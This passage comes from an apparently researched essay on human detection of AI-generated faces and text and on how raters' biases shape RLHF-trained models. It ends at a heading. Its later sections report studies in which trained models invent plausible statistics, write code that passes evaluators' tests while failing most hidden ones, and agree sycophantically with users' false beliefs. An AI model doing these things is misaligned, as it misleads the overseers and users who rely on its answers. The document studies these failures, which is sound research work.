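These experiments leave open why people so often prefer the AI version when they don't know the source. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that language models produce kitsch, work that looks like art but is meant to appeal to a mass audience, because of how developers train them. Under the philosopher Tomas Kulka's definition, which they adopt, kitsch depicts something that reliably stirs a common emotion, such as love or nostalgia. Its subject is instantly recognisable, which requires competent execution in a conventional style. It also adds nothing to what people already felt or thought about that subject.

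Klinge and colleagues connect each of these features to how language models work. A model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text, so it tends to produce common phrases and themes. Some systems also exclude unlikely words, much as the truncation trick keeps an image generator from producing unusual faces. Training on preference data then rewards text that raters like. Klinge and colleagues add that a model has no inner life and so has nothing of its own to express, which is a philosophical claim that an experiment on readers cannot test.

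One of their examples, which they find competent but lifeless, is an imitation of Lord Byron about a sad woman with "lips that speak of endless love", taken from Porter and Machery's study. The computer scientist Ernest Davis is harsher in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

Klinge and colleagues explain the appeal of such writing with hedonic fluency, the psychological theory that people prefer things that are easier to process. The theory also explains why people like average or typical examples of a category, which connects it to the AI-generated faces. Cameron Jones, who ran the Turing tests with Bergen, similarly compares AI models in Il Foglio to an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to nearly everyone.

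To test whether readers notice the kitsch, Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories from a competition for very short fiction. They had GPT-4o reduce each one to its premise and write a new story from that premise. In a pilot study, 60 people compared the stories without knowing their sources and split almost evenly over which was kitschier. These participants meant different things by the word, so in the main study, 101 new participants chose one of four definitions before they compared the stories.

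| Chosen definition of kitsch | Participants | AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

People who chose one of the first two definitions, which match those in the academic literature, usually found the AI story kitschier, while people who took kitsch to mean bad art usually found the human story kitschier. Across all four groups, participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons. Those who defined kitsch as easy reading had an estimated 80% chance of enjoying the AI story more when they thought it was kitschier, and a 52% chance when they did not.

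This supports the idea that accessible writing wins votes, but the experiment did not vary how accessible the stories were. It also used ten pairs of stories and one model, and participants chose their own definitions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Klinge and colleagues doubt that any change in training would solve the problem. But a researcher in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes training a model further on a particular author's books, after which even expert readers often preferred its writing. A defender of the kitsch argument could answer that borrowing a style someone else invented is exactly what kitsch does.

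Many people would also deny that readers who prefer such writing are making a mistake. Lasky, whose own work was among the human poems, told the Washington Post that there is room for all poets, even robot poets. Weisberg thinks AI stories can be at least as good as human ones. Klinge and colleagues themselves cite psychological research that treats the taste for kitsch as an ordinary need for comfort and security, strongest when people feel vulnerable.

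When raters are asked which story is more enjoyable, they can reasonably favor the one that is easier to read. This preference becomes a problem when someone treats enjoyment as a measure of originality or depth, which is why Klinge and colleagues warn against judging AI art by enjoyment alone. A reader can prefer the imitation of Byron to Chaucer without making a mistake, but would be wrong to conclude that a machine must have written the Chaucer.

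## Confidence, expertise and training

A person who often misjudges where a face or text came from can still give useful answers if they are less sure of the wrong ones. Metacognitive sensitivity, which meta-d′ measures, is how well someone's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes, not how confident they are overall. Someone who is 90% confident in every answer has none, even if nearly all the answers are right, because their confidence doesn't indicate which ones to check. Sensitivity would be high in a person who is right only 55% of the time but feels sure only when they are right.

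In Miller and colleagues' experiment, confidence was misleading, perhaps because people took signs of AI for signs of a human and vice versa. Confidence is also uninformative when someone is purely guessing, because they have no reason to feel surer when they happen to be right. Metacognitive sensitivity therefore depends partly on ability at the task, so looking first for people who are better at the task helps to find those who know when they are wrong.

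### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. They make up 1% to 2% of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 of them alongside 89 motivated volunteers whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Each person judged 200 White faces, half of them synthetic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 (Dolan, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, 2026).

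The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the controls 50.7%. With a difference of this size (Cohen's d = 0.55), a randomly chosen super-recogniser would outscore a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time.

Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognisers did 15% better than a typical sample. If that means percentage points, typical viewers were right about 42% of the time, almost exactly what Miller and colleagues had found. So the controls, who were at chance, did not show the reversal seen in typical viewers, perhaps because they were more motivated or somewhat better with faces than most people.

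UNSW Sydney reports that people were consistently confident in their ability, even when their performance did not justify it. Dolan reports that super-recognisers were more likely to be correct when they felt highly confident, while the controls' confidence had no relationship to their accuracy. These accounts are compatible because the first is about how confident people were overall and the second is about which answers they were confident in. We would expect the controls' result from people who were close to guessing.

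Super-recognisers seem to have done better because they correctly treated averageness as a sign that a face was AI-generated. Dunn and colleagues used neural networks trained to identify faces to estimate where each face lay in face-space, and found that the AI faces were closer to the centre, where the most average faces lie. Super-recognisers, unlike controls, were more likely to call a face AI if it was near the centre. This fits Ivory and Nightingale's finding that averageness had little influence on ordinary viewers' accuracy. The controls relied more on age, and often assumed that older-looking faces were real.

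The advantage may not be specific to faces. Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images* describes research by Isabel Gauthier, Jason Chow and Rankin McGugin in which people who were better at telling similar-looking objects apart were also better at spotting AI faces.

Dunn and colleagues then simulated group decisions. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy significantly, but combining controls' answers did not. A simple calculation helps explain the difference. If eight people are each right 57.3% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss is right about 66% of the time. If each is right 50.7% of the time, the vote is right less than 52% of the time, and if each is right 42% of the time, like the typical viewers, it is right only about 33% of the time. Real people's errors overlap,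 so these figures are only illustrations, but asking more people doesn't help when most of them misread the same cue.

### Training people to look for flaws

Most training has taught people to look for rendering flaws. Nightingale and Farid's tutorial and feedback brought accuracy to 59%. In another experiment, cited by Gray and colleagues, three groups that were each trained differently all scored around 60%, compared with 51% for untrained people, but the differences were not statistically significant.

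Gray and colleagues tested a training procedure that takes about five minutes. Participants saw six synthetic faces, each with a note on what was wrong with it, such as a "middle tooth" or hair that looked odd where it met the face. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each answer, and saw the flawed examples again. The table compares separate groups of trained and untrained people. Its controls are members of the public recruited through Prolific.

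| Group | Synthetic faces detected, one at a time | d′, one at a time | Correct, real and synthetic side by side | d′, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% | 0.58 |

The controls' detection of synthetic faces rose from 31% to 51%, which is only chance level. Part of the rise came from a change in response bias. Before training, both groups leaned towards answering "real" (c was a little above 0.3), and afterwards neither group leaned either way. Working backwards from the average d′ and c suggests that the trained controls also called roughly 51% of the real faces "not real", up from about 46%, so they could barely tell synthetic faces from real ones. Training did improve their sensitivity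 enough to remove the reversal.

Super-recognisers caught many more synthetic faces with training. By the same estimate, they called about 37% of the real faces "not real" whether or not they were trained.

The gains were smaller in the side-by-side test, which response bias does not affect. Training raised the controls' accuracy by six percentage points and the super-recognisers' by ten.

A lesson about flaws helped super-recognisers at least as much as it helped controls. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers normally use other cues, since the lesson should have helped them less if they already relied on spotting flaws. Dunn and colleagues' results also suggest that they use other cues. A second untrained control group took about as long over each face as the super-recognisers did but was no more accurate than the faster controls, so greater care does not seem to explain the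 super-recognisers' advantage.

Without training, the super-recognisers in Dunn and colleagues' experiment performed above chance, while those in Gray and colleagues' did not. Gray and colleagues attribute the difference to their newer generator, StyleGAN3. They also expect training on flaws to become less effective as generators improve. Similarly, in experiments with morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces, training helped people detect morphs when the images had blurred hair and jawlines, but not after researchers removed those flaws and could teach only subtler signs.

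### Training people to use their impressions

In February 2026, UNSW Sydney suggested that people could not easily learn to spot AI faces, because super-recognisers had only limited success. Four months later, a team that included some of the same researchers reported that people could learn to spot them.

*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that people notice the differences between AI and real faces but misinterpret them. In a laboratory at the Australian National University, 45 participants rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportions, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told participants which faces were AI-generated, but not how the qualities differed between AI and real faces, so participants had to work that out from the examples.

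Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that were not part of it. In one test, they had to pick out the AI face shown alongside two real ones. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, every participant improved, and several came close to 100%.

Guessing would give 33% on this test and 50% on Gray and colleagues', so the percentages are not directly comparable. Under the standard assumptions for three items, the average scores convert to a d′ of about 0.2 before training and about 1.65 after. That is a much larger gain than the 0.42 that Gray and colleagues' controls achieved with single faces, although Dawel and colleagues' training took about an hour instead of five minutes. Participants' starting score of 40% was above chance, so they did not show a reversal on this test even before training.

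A second group took the tests twice without any training, which showed that the improvement did not come from simply repeating the test. But that comparison cannot show which part of the training worked, because trained participants both rated the six qualities and saw about 100 faces with the correct answers. Nightingale and Farid's participants also received the correct answers for 128 faces and reached only 59%, which suggests that feedback alone is not enough. However, they saw faces from an older generator and had learned to look for flaws, which may have drawn their attention away from more useful cues. A stricter test would show two groups the same labelled faces and have only one group rate the qualities.

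Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training. Confidence should start to track accuracy once people stop mistaking signs of AI for signs of a real human, even if they haven't gained a separate ability to judge their own answers. Showing that they had gained this ability would require a larger rise in meta-d′ than the improvement in d′ predicts. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because trained participants had a better idea of which answers they could rely on either way.

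Researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the experiment and found that the training also worked online. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), one of them, Eric Mah, says the new participants improved just as much. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, quotes another, Jim Tanaka, as saying that accuracy rose "by nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That is somewhat less than the rise from 40% to 80% if he meant percentage points, and much less if he meant a relative increase, but he may have been describing a different test.

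All the training and test faces came from StyleGAN3, so the results do not show whether the skill carries over to diffusion models.

### People who write with chatbots

Some readers can identify AI text very accurately without any training. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, along with articles that language models wrote to match each one's headline and subheading. Nine native English speakers were paid $2 per article to judge whether a human or an AI wrote it and explain why.

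Four of the nine either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they detected 57% of the AI articles but mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used language models for editing, copywriting or creative writing. They detected 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3.

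Both groups were confident despite the huge difference in their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the inexperienced readers averaged 4.03 and the frequent users 4.39. An employer would have learned very little about the readers' skill from their confidence.

The inexperienced readers misread cues much as Jakesch and colleagues' participants had. They suspected any unusual or fancy word, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also thought correct grammar was a sign of a human author, although the human writers made more grammatical errors than the models. They attributed neutral writing to AI, which led them to misjudge many human articles.

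Only the five frequent users continued to the other four sets of 60 articles. A model had paraphrased some of these articles, and OpenAI's o1-Pro had written others with instructions to sound more human ("humanised" in the table). The table shows the percentage of AI articles that readers detected and the results for GPTZero, the commercial detector that had done well on the Turing-test transcripts.

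| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Annotator 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| Annotator 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| Other three (range) | 90–97 | 93–100 | 93–100 | 93–100 | 90–100 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 97 | 100 | 77 | 47 |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but individual readers were less reliable. Annotator 2 relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but did not know which words Claude overused, and labeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI-generated. Annotator 3 treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-Pro's articles were informal enough to be mistaken for human writing.

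The sample is very small, and Russell and colleagues did not choose the experts at random. One of the first five people they hired was nearly perfect, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which is good evidence that the first result was not a fluke. But people who edit and write for a living may read more closely than others anyway, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of being a professional writer.

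*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found similar accuracy with more varied texts. Its 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time across 16 datasets in nine languages. The machine text tended to be less concrete and less varied than the human text, and to miss cultural nuances. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human accuracy, so their annotators should not be taken as typical readers.

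### When experience does not help

A larger group did much worse in *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), where 214 people judged texts from a collection of 500, half of them AI-generated, in ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They found factual and highly structured texts easier to identify than more complex genres. They improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% as they went along, although they judged more than 40 texts each on average. Feedback after each answer made no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, and familiarity with language models did not reliably help interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

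Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers chose the readers. Russell and colleagues recruited people who resembled a top performer, and Wang and colleagues were looking for the upper limit, while Kalashnikova and colleagues tested a wider range of people.

The kind of experience also seems to matter. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced group, which did no better than chance, included people who used chatbots for tasks other than writing. Someone who edits AI drafts every day has to notice and remove their repeated phrases, while someone who asks a chatbot for facts or help with code has little reason to pay attention to its style. A survey that measures only how often people use chatbots would group them together.

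Length may be another reason. A model has far more chances to repeat itself or end on a vague, optimistic note in an article of several hundred words than in an online profile or an eight-message conversation.

Finally, style may help explain the difference, because most of the models in these article tests wrote in their usual style, whereas the chat partners that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators were prompted to adopt a persona. But four of Russell and colleagues' five experts still recognized articles from models told to sound human, which weakens this explanation. Those experts may have succeeded because the articles were long. Testing them on short conversations with a persona-prompted model would help to separate the effects of length and style.

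### How long the skills last

People can learn to recognise the output of a particular generator, but researchers know less about how long the benefit lasts. Gray and colleagues did not retest their participants later, and Dawel and colleagues do not yet know whether theirs will retain the skill. But Gray and colleagues cite another training method for faces whose effect lasted at least 20 days. The skill could also become outdated as generators change, even if people remember what they learned.

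Skill at spotting flaws will likely become outdated fastest. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove the flaws people have learned to look for.

Dawel and colleagues hope that training on overall impressions will last longer, because they think generative AI is inherently biased towards typical output. The evidence from diffusion models is mixed. Adobe Firefly's faces measured closer to the average than real faces, which fits the theory. But people in a study by Ivory and colleagues rated the real faces as less distinctive than the Firefly ones. Someone who had learned from StyleGAN3 that forgettable faces tend to be synthetic would be misled by that cue when judging Firefly faces, and might feel most confident about the ones they got wrong.

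Knowledge of how chatbots write has a similar weakness. Annotator 2's vocabulary cues worked less well on a model from another company, and Zhao and colleagues' participants still relied on length after GPT-5's answers had stopped being longer than people's. Developers and users can also deliberately make text harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues told models how their writing differed from human writing, and in more than half of cases this partly closed the gap.

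Confidence may not fall as quickly as accuracy. When Russell and colleagues' experts judged articles by o1-Pro, their average confidence fell only from about 4.4 to 4.2, although one of them now missed five out of six AI articles. Amy Dawel told UNSW Sydney that people who have played with popular tools such as ChatGPT or DALL·E can become overconfident, because those tools' images do not show how realistic the best generators have become. The examples are questionable, since Kramer and colleagues found a reversal with DALL·E faces, but anyone who learned from an older generator could become overconfident in the same way.

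Dawel and colleagues' training takes only about an hour, so repeating it with newer faces would be quick, though nobody has yet shown that it works with other generators. Each round would need new examples whose origin is known for certain, and new tests of both accuracy and confidence.

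## How raters' errors enter preference data and trained models

Raters who produce preference data say which answer is better, not who wrote it. But if they misread features of an answer in the way that people misread faces and online profiles, training could turn their mistakes into a model's habits. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters judge answers partly by surface cues, such as length, confidence or friendliness.
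2. These cues can change while the correctness of the answer stays the same.
3. Training pushes a model towards whatever raters choose, including the cues.
4. No independent check on correctness intervenes.

If all four are true, a model can become more appealing without becoming more accurate.

The premise that raters misjudge correctness needs its own evidence, because people can misjudge who made something without misjudging whether it is correct. Raters can look up a claim or work through a calculation, but they can't check a stranger's face in the same way.

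The origin experiments show how a system can exploit errors that people share. Even Jakesch and colleagues' weak classifier could select AI profiles that people took for human more often than they did real ones. Preference training also favours outputs that a model of human judgment scores highly, though that judgment is about quality rather than origin. Raters' beliefs about origin could also affect their ratings directly, though that effect was tiny for the unlabelled poems.

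### From choices to a trained model

A simple model shows how raters' errors could spread. Let a rater's score for an answer be

u = q + b·s

where q is the answer's quality, s is its surface appeal, and b is the weight that the rater gives to appeal. The chance that the rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns the score, u, but it can't learn the quality, q, because a rater's choice doesn't show how much of the score came from quality.

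When developers then train the main model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The whole process has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse its ideal result. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training push harder. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means a harder push.)

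Suppose a correct answer has no surface appeal, a wrong answer has plenty, and b is 0.8. The starting model gives each answer half the time.

| Answer | Quality q | Appeal s | Score u | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Wrong | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 50% | 77% | 99.8% |

Raters choose the wrong answer in 65% of comparisons, a fairly mild preference, but after heavy training the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

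Raters who care about appeal can still improve a model as long as quality outweighs appeal, because training amplifies whichever answer is ahead. If b were 0.4, the correct answer would win 55% of comparisons, and training at β = 0.1 would raise its share to 88%. In this example, the two answers tie at b = 0.5, and above that training favors the incorrect one.

The starting model also affects the result. If it gave the wrong answer 1% of the time before training, it would do so 3% of the time after training at β = 0.5, but 80% of the time at β = 0.1.

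Shapira and colleagues also point out that a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect of training as it gets stronger. Suppose that every correct answer scores 1 and nearly every wrong answer scores 0, but one wrong answer in a hundred scores 2. If half the model's answers are wrong at the start, training at β = 0.5 cuts that share to 17%. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, raises it to more than 99%, because the model now gives the rare high-scoring answer nearly every time. A developer who tried only the weaker setting would see accuracy improve and have no warning that stronger training would make it collapse.

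All these figures assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real system has. But the two steps do not depend on the exact numbers or on one type of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the premise that reward models can absorb annotators' biases and training can then amplify them.

### Why more raters may not help

Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of u more precise but does not move it closer to q. With 100 comparisons of the two answers in the table, a developer would estimate the gap between their scores as 0.6, give or take 0.2. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.02, but the estimate would still be 0.6.

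Majority votes can make the problem worse. If five raters vote on each pair and the reward model is trained only on which answer won, the wrong answer wins 76% of the time instead of 65%. The reward model would learn a reward gap of about 1.14, and training at β = 0.5 would raise the wrong answer's share to 91% instead of 77%.

As with the groups of eight face judges, voting helps only if each person is right more often than not, and this matters more in larger groups. In a group of 101 people, the majority is right about 95% of the time if each person is right 58% of the time, but only about 5% of the time if each is right 42% of the time, as the untrained controls were when Gray and colleagues showed them pairs of faces.

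Both results assume that people make their errors independently and that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that, out of every ten items, 90% of people get each of four right and only 10% get each of the other six right. Average accuracy is still 42%, but the majority is right 40% of the time instead of 5%. Pooling gives each item the answer that most people lean towards, so it improves accuracy on the items most people get right and reduces it on the items most people get wrong.

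This may be one reason the evidence on pooling face judgments is mixed. *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (Kramer and Cartledge, 2024) found that performance improved as more people's answers were combined, while averaging two answers from the same person hardly helped. But Dunn and colleagues found no benefit from combining the answers of people who were not super-recognisers.

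Pooling people's answers can help a lot when individuals already do better than chance. *Warning*, an experiment on speech deepfakes, measured how well people ranked fake clips as more suspicious than real ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Individual listeners who had heard no examples beforehand scored about 74%, and their averaged answers scored almost 96%.

For larger crowds, Kramer and Cartledge got their best results by choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer. Each participant also estimated how many others would agree with them, and the researchers chose the answer that was more common than people had predicted. This method can select an informed minority's answer if its members know that most people will be fooled. It might help correct a bias that raters share, but they tested it on judgments of faces, not the quality of answers.

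### Tone and factual errors

Experiments on tone provide the first direct evidence that surface cues affect judgments of correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts for overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts sounded. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves.

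Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. In cautious texts, they marked more factual errors than in texts written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers apparently mistook caution for a sign of error, much as people mistook good proportions for a sign of a real face.

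Crowdworkers also neglected a useful cue, the complexity of the text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex texts, but the number that crowdworkers marked did not vary significantly with complexity.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that a confident tone caused the higher scores, because a better answer may also sound more confident. But another experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that general impressions do affect judgments of accuracy. When crowdworkers saw answers next to the wrong request, such as a description of a different product, they marked those answers as less factual, even though a description of the wrong product can be true.

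Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did, so a single quality score can hide these errors. The research's main weakness is that the people testing the hypothesis also set the standard of accuracy by checking the 300 examples themselves.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Biased ratings are harmful only if training exploits them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by comparing people's judgments of a model's answers from before and after its training.

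In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

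Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models. A general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, and a task-specific one learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a similar number of simple tests.

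| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Because the models' accuracy barely changed, the table also shows which answers received the extra approvals. Evaluators make a mistake when they approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. For programs, mistakes rose by as much as approvals did, so nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward model, mistakes rose by 15.6 points and approvals by only 6.0, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

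With that reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If the model was right about half the time, they approved roughly 48% of its correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about −0.4. This estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the 65% only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. But it suggests that people can misjudge correctness in the same way they misjudge the origin of a face, with wrong answers seeming correct more often than correct ones do. With the general reward model, evaluators were wrong 48.2% of the time, which is close to guessing and not a clear reversal.

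After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

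Lower effort does not explain why evaluators did worse, since they used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both models had only seven billion parameters and dated from around 2023, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems.

### Agreement with the user

The best-studied example of a model learning to please is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among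 the best predictors of those choices. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers choose, for each of 266 common misconceptions, between a persuasive response that agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not use the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Pooling raters' choices should therefore help with the easier misconceptions, where most people already choose correctly.

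The reward model for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing response above an unexplained correction for 95% of all the misconceptions. The second figure may reflect a preference for explanations as much as for agreement, because the agreeing responses were detailed and the unexplained corrections were not.

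Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used its scores to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of its own reinforcement learning. It was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so some of the tendency must have come from earlier stages of training.

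Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and much of the earlier research did not separate this from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied the grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer data set with raters from five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

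| Preference data | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often, and in many cases agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. Results for invalid moral and interpersonal claims differ so much that the source of the ratings seems to matter more than any universal preference for agreement.

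A small gap in the data may still matter, because training can enlarge it. In HH-RLHF, leaving out ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time. If two responses differed in nothing else, the formula implies that the trained model would choose the more agreeable one 67% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Real responses differ in many other ways, so these figures show only how little we can infer about a preference's effect from its size.

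To measure what reward models had learned, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Several public reward models gave higher average scores to agreement on 30% to 40% of the questions and favoured corrections on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, as the formula predicts.

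Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose a response that endorses a false belief because the response seems kinder or because the rater shares the belief. If shared beliefs are important, data should be more biased when the person who writes a question also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, has the largest gap for invalid moral claims, which fits this idea, but the three data sets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

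Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that followed written grading criteria. Criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. They chose these values because they were likely to cause this problem, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models without further training.

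### Length, lists and jargon

A reward model can also rely on a surface cue more heavily than the people whose choices it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they compared four reward models' scores with the majority choice of three people on each of 100 pairs.

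The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They scored the longer response higher 60.1% of the time and the response with a list higher 89.5% of the time. People also liked lists, so there was little disagreement about them. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. In the formula, the reward models learned a larger b than the raters', with the opposite sign.

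Reward models may favor features such as lists and jargon partly because, in ordinary preference data, these accompany other qualities that raters value. When only one of two responses in the training data contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Raters may have chosen some of those responses because they were more thorough or better informed, but a reward model can learn to favor the list or the jargon itself. It can learn to favor length in the same way, because longer answers are often more complete. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website produced longer answers of lower quality.

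Given these results, a trained model's preference for jargon does not prove that raters like jargon, and better raters might not remove that preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs. They rewrote responses that raters had rejected to include one of the five features, and trained the reward models to score these versions below the responses that raters had chosen. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, with almost no loss on a standard test of reward models. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected them.

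AI systems used as judges instead of reward models had the same problem. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

### The GPT-4o update

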